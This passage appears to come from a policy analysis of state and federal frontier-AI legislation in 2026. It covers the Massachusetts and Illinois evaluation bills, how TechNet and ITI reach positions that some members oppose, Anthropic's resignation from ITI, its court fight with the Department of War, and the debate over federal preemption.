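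An auditor of the kind Illinois requires can conclude that a company has fully followed its framework, even if the framework is poor. The Massachusetts evaluators would work independently of the framework. They would have access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and would say publicly whether they disagreed with the company's assessment of the risks. They would also assess how far the models could automate AI research. The evaluators could not be financially dependent on the company, but it could pay them market rates as long as the payment didn't depend on their findings.

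*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Anthropic's position had changed somewhat since August 2024, when it worried that SB 1047's audits would let California bring back detailed supervision of developers. The Massachusetts bill could raise the same concern, because it would have the state's Attorney General publish standards for evaluators.

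OpenAI objected that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that might protect against the risks legislators feared, and that differing state rules would cause confusion. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. Frequent evaluations would take up staff time, but the Senate's amendment doesn't require a developer to wait for one before releasing a model, and Ryan reported that the state could not use the findings to halt development.

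PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Google also opposed the proposal. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, so developers could not be sure what would count as compliance. This is a fair criticism of the timetable, because the evaluations could begin as early as 1 January 2027, while the Attorney General would have a year after the act took effect to produce the standards.

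CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) made a similar argument about an earlier proposal in the Massachusetts House. They opposed a requirement for annual audits in CCIA's *House Bill 5562, Amendment 166* (2026) because there were no recognised standards or licences for auditors, and asked the state to study the matter first, as Virginia had decided to do. They added that small businesses and startups could least afford the audits, although the amendment applied only to large frontier developers. A week earlier, CCIA and SIIA (2026) had also opposed the underlying transparency requirements.

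TechNet did not sign the letter on audits, and no TechNet letter on the Massachusetts proposal has been found. Google and OpenAI are TechNet members, but they lobbied in their own names, so on present evidence the Massachusetts dispute is between companies, not between Anthropic and TechNet.

The proposal has not become law. The House version of the economic development bill contains no rules on frontier AI, and a conference committee of legislators from both chambers has been negotiating a common text since 30 July. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reported that the talks were still stuck on 3 December. Both chambers must pass an agreed version by 5 January 2027, when the session ends and unfinished bills expire.

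## How a trade association reaches a position and what a dissenting member can do

Google and OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts proposal in their own names, so outsiders know which companies objected and why. When TechNet takes a position, outsiders see only the result and have to infer most of the steps that led to it. TechNet calls its positions "member-endorsed", but we have found no public rule on who votes, how the votes count, or what happens when a member objects.

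### From a member's opinion to a signed letter

The process probably starts with TechNet's staff, who track bills and propose positions on them. There are hundreds of state bills a year, too many for members to debate each one. More likely, members agree on general principles, such as a preference for national rules over state ones, and staff apply these to each bill. TechNet's weekly report gives members a chance to object to a position. If the system works this way, a member that doesn't object is treated as agreeing.

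Members can discuss the most important bills in committee. TechNet holds monthly meetings where members discuss federal policy and the association's own business. It may have a similar committee for state bills, but it doesn't list one among its services.

The Executive Council, which *TechNet taps Zoom COO to lead board* (Axios, 2025) treats as TechNet's board, would be the natural place to settle a serious dispute. Aparna Bawa, chief operating officer of the video-calling company Zoom, became its chair in January 2025, the month Wiener introduced SB 53. Kerry McLean, general counsel of the accounting-software company Intuit, became vice chair. Neither company was an obvious target of the bill. In November 2026, TechNet (2026) announced that Apple's Jennifer Newstead had joined the council, where Google and Amazon already had seats. We found no announcement of a seat for Anthropic.

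When TechNet works with other associations, it also has to agree with them on a text. CalChamber's lobbyist signed the 2024 letters on SB 1047 for the whole group, so TechNet's main choices were to add its name, ask for changes or stay out. A TechNet member that wanted a sentence changed would have had to persuade TechNet, and TechNet would then have had to persuade CalChamber, whose members come from every industry.

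The Massachusetts High Technology Council's *Guiding Principles* (2026) states that the chief executives of member companies take part in decisions about the council's programmes, and that members should "where appropriate, lend their voice publicly in support of shared priorities". TechNet is not known to ask its members for public support, and Anthropic has contradicted it in public without any visible penalty.

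### How the voting rule can change the position

This hypothetical example does not describe TechNet's actual rules. An association has 100 members, and a bill would regulate five of them. Four oppose the bill and one supports it. The five are large companies that each pay ten times as much in dues as an ordinary member. If an ordinary member pays one unit, the association collects 50 units from the five and 95 from everyone else, for a total of 145.

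| Rule | Votes the four opponents need from the other 95 members for the association to oppose the bill | Votes the one supporter needs from the other 95 for the association to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All 95, plus the supporter | All 95, plus the four opponents |
| Majority of members | 47 | 50 |
| Majority weighted by dues | 33 | 63 |

If decisions must be unanimous, the one supporter can stop the association from opposing the bill but cannot make it support the bill. Under simple majority rule, companies that the bill doesn't affect decide the outcome. Weighting votes by dues helps the four opponents considerably, because they then need to win over only about a third of the other members.

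Many of the other 95 members might not vote. If none did, and the association counted only the votes cast, the bill's opponents would win by four to one, or by 40 to 10 if votes were weighted by dues. The association could then tell legislators that a group of 100 companies opposed the bill, although only four had voted against it.

TechNet's record reveals very little about how it reaches a position. It signed the request to veto SB 1047 after Amodei had written that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If Anthropic also objected inside TechNet, TechNet does not require unanimity. But Anthropic had not asked Newsom to sign the bill, and may not have tried to stop TechNet from opposing it.

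### Why TechNet opposed bills that Anthropic favoured

The simplest explanation is that TechNet takes the position most of its members hold. OpenAI and Google both objected to SB 1047, and companies that only buy AI models may have worried that regulation would raise prices. TechNet's softer position on SB 53 also fits this explanation if its members found that bill easier to accept. In July 2026, TechNet responded to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan on evaluating AI models, by welcoming the "continued evolution of the conversation" without endorsing the bill. A group with divided members might well respond this way, but so might a united group that was still negotiating.

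TechNet's objection that SB 53 went too easy on smaller developers is harder to explain this way. The argument suited large developers such as Google, but most TechNet members had nothing to gain from it. The few members that SB 53 regulated may have had disproportionate influence, or TechNet may have accepted a point that mattered more to CalChamber and CCIA, which signed the same letter.

Companies may also use TechNet to make arguments they would rather not make themselves. This doesn't fit SB 1047 well, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected in their own names. It fits Massachusetts even less well, because The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the companies disagreed openly there. It fits SB 53 better, since much of the opposition on record in September 2025 came from associations, but a company may also have stayed quiet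 because it didn't mind the bill.

TechNet may instead have kept a position it took before Anthropic joined. That could explain its stance on SB 1047, which it had already opposed twice by then, but not its stance on SB 53. Wiener introduced that bill seven months after Anthropic joined, and TechNet took a new and milder position on it. TechNet still held the general view behind the 2024 letters, that the federal government rather than the states should write the rules for AI development.

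The record is most consistent with TechNet following the members who care most about a bill, within a general policy that predates Anthropic. It doesn't show whether those members persuaded TechNet's staff or the staff reached the same view on their own.

We found no documented case of another member publicly breaking with TechNet over a state AI bill. OpenAI comes closest. Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois audit bill before the legislature passed it in May 2026. TechNet's position on that bill is unknown, so OpenAI may not have been disagreeing with it.

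### Silence, a separate letter or resignation

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Objections carry more weight when the member could plausibly leave. But the members who care most are often the first to go, so fewer remain to press the organisation to change.

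A company that disagrees with its trade association can also stay silent in public. This avoids a quarrel, and makes sense if the bill matters little to the company or if the company hopes to change the association's position in private. But legislators may then assume the association speaks for the company.

A member can correct that impression by sending a separate letter, as Anthropic did on both California bills. Anthropic could ask for its own amendments and still receive TechNet's help on other subjects, but its dues helped pay for lobbying against what it wanted. A member that resigns stops paying dues and makes the disagreement public, but it gives up whatever influence it had on the association's next position.

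### Anthropic's exit from ITI

Anthropic resigned from ITI in September 2026. According to Curi's article for Axios, ITI had written the week before to the Armed Services Committees of the House and Senate, asking them to remove three bills from the annual defence policy bill. Anthropic supported all three:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the Commerce Department notify Congress before it approved exports of sensitive chips to adversarial nations, and give Congress time to review the licences.
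- The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips, to make smuggling harder.

ITI said the bills would hurt American dominance in world markets. It also called the AI OVERWATCH Act's 18-month review period, which legislators had already cut from two years, "an eternity". Supporters replied that existing export controls could easily lapse or change, and that the bills would keep the best chips and chipmaking tools away from China's military and AI companies. The bills had a real chance of passing because the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved all three with support from both parties, and senators had put them in a package of amendments to the defence bill after technical help from the White House.

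ITI explained the resignation by pointing to the "broad consensus position of the ITI membership" against the bills, and said its members were "aligned". A broad consensus can leave room for one dissenter, as this one did. But ITI didn't say how many members were for and against the bills, and the phrase doesn't distinguish members that actively opposed them from members that had no view. Nvidia, an ITI member that sells AI chips, had an obvious commercial interest in the question, but many others probably had much less. Anthropic's departure also made it easier for ITI to call its members united, which is the effect Hirschman warned about.

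Anthropic did not explain in the article why it left ITI over chips when it had only written separate letters over California's AI bills. One difference is that TechNet wanted changes to SB 53, most of which would have left the bill's disclosure rules in place, while ITI wanted Congress to drop three bills entirely. TechNet did want all of SB 1047 dropped, but Anthropic had its own doubts about that bill.

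### What an association can do for a member in court

The strongest evidence for staying in a trade association comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic had sought limits on the military's use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About 90 minutes later, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could not do business with it. The department then issued formal decisions under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

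On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the decision it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the military's needs during a conflict against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

Two weeks later, TechNet, ITI, CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association argued that the harm went well beyond one company. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said members that relied on Claude might have to rebuild products without knowing exactly what the decision prohibited. As representatives of other companies, the associations were better placed than Anthropic to describe these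 problems.

The associations also argued that Congress requires an agency to give a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond before taking this kind of action, and that the department had skipped the required steps. They thought the department had turned a disagreement about contract terms into a finding about national security. They warned that technology companies would have less reason to sell to the government if agencies could do this whenever they disliked a supplier's terms. They agreed with Anthropic that the department had violated the company's right to free speech by retaliating against it.

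The California court ruled for Anthropic in August, and TechNet said the judge had cited its main arguments. The appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge on 25 September. On 21 October, TechNet and the same three partners asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A month later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

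ITI signed the October brief even though Anthropic had resigned from ITI the month before, so Anthropic got this help without being a member. ITI still had other members to protect, many of which sold to the government. A company that resigns is more certain to lose the weekly reports, the meetings with policymakers and the chance to object before a letter goes out.

### Federal preemption

TechNet and Anthropic have also disagreed about federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2025, Congress was considering a budget bill that would pause state laws on AI development. TechNet's *Get the Facts* supported the pause, arguing that it would give Congress time to write national rules and that differing state laws hurt small companies most. Amodei opposed the ten-year pause in a New York Times essay on 5 June, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls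 for AI transparency* reported.

TechNet claimed that Americans wanted the pause, citing a poll from the same day in which 76 percent of voters supported a single national standard for AI development. The poll was weak evidence for this claim because a voter could want a national standard and still object to suspending state laws before one existed.

When Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a version of the pause, Linda Moore applauded them in TechNet's *Statement on a Cruz-Blackburn Agreement Addressing the Pause on State AI Legislation*. The pause did not become law, but TechNet continued to support preemption. It called President Trump's later executive order against state AI laws "an important step". After he proposed a national framework in March 2026, TechNet again said federal rules were essential.

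In its June 2026 Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) said Congress should not override state laws on catastrophic risk unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. Until then, states should keep all their powers. Anthropic said that even such a law should displace only state rules on the specific functions Congress had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators, and that a developer that followed the federal rules should still be open to lawsuits under state law.

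The two positions overlap more than this suggests. In a second fact sheet under the same title, TechNet said well-designed preemption would leave states free to protect children and consumers and to regulate harmful uses of AI. Anthropic also wants to leave those subjects to the states, and neither objects to national rules for frontier developers. But TechNet was willing to suspend state laws while Congress worked on a replacement, whereas Anthropic wanted to see a strong replacement before giving up any state law.

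A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act offered a possible compromise. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft combined federal rules on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers with a three-year limit on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. TechNet called a June 2026 proposal from Obernolte and Trahan, probably this draft, "a constructive starting point".

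Anthropic's position became less clear in October, when Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws Anthropic had supported. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm from a limited set of causes, on the scale set in SB 53.

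The draft fits parts of the June framework. It leaves child-safety and civil-rights laws alone, and the framework had listed court approval as one way to prevent abuse of the power to block models. But the federal rules it offers in exchange look weaker than those Anthropic had demanded. Evaluators could certify themselves, with no federal standards or licences. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Anthropic had called this danger "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

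### Whether Anthropic supports rules that favour itself

Critics suspect that Anthropic's policy positions serve its business. SB 53 required little that the company was not already doing. Limits on chip exports could hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic sells access to models that run on servers it controls, so restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could remove cheaper alternatives. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign an open letter against such restrictions. Google and OpenAI both signed.

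Amodei denied that Anthropic had lobbied for a ban on open-weight models (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*). On state laws, Anthropic answers that it has supported exemptions for smaller companies. Its June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic also proposed that fines rise with a company's worldwide revenue and that the government have the power to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's.

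The exemptions are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to burden startups. They are a weaker answer to the same claim about its large competitors, since new rules may burden them more than they burden Anthropic. The leaked bill prompted almost the opposite complaint, that Anthropic wanted lenient rules for itself. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry".

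Anthropic's support for a rule that suits it is weak evidence of its motives either way, since the rule might also reduce risk. Its dispute with the Department of War is more informative. Anthropic kept its limits on military use and lost government business as a result, which shows it will sometimes accept lost revenue for a policy it believes in. However, those limits applied to its own contracts and not to its competitors.
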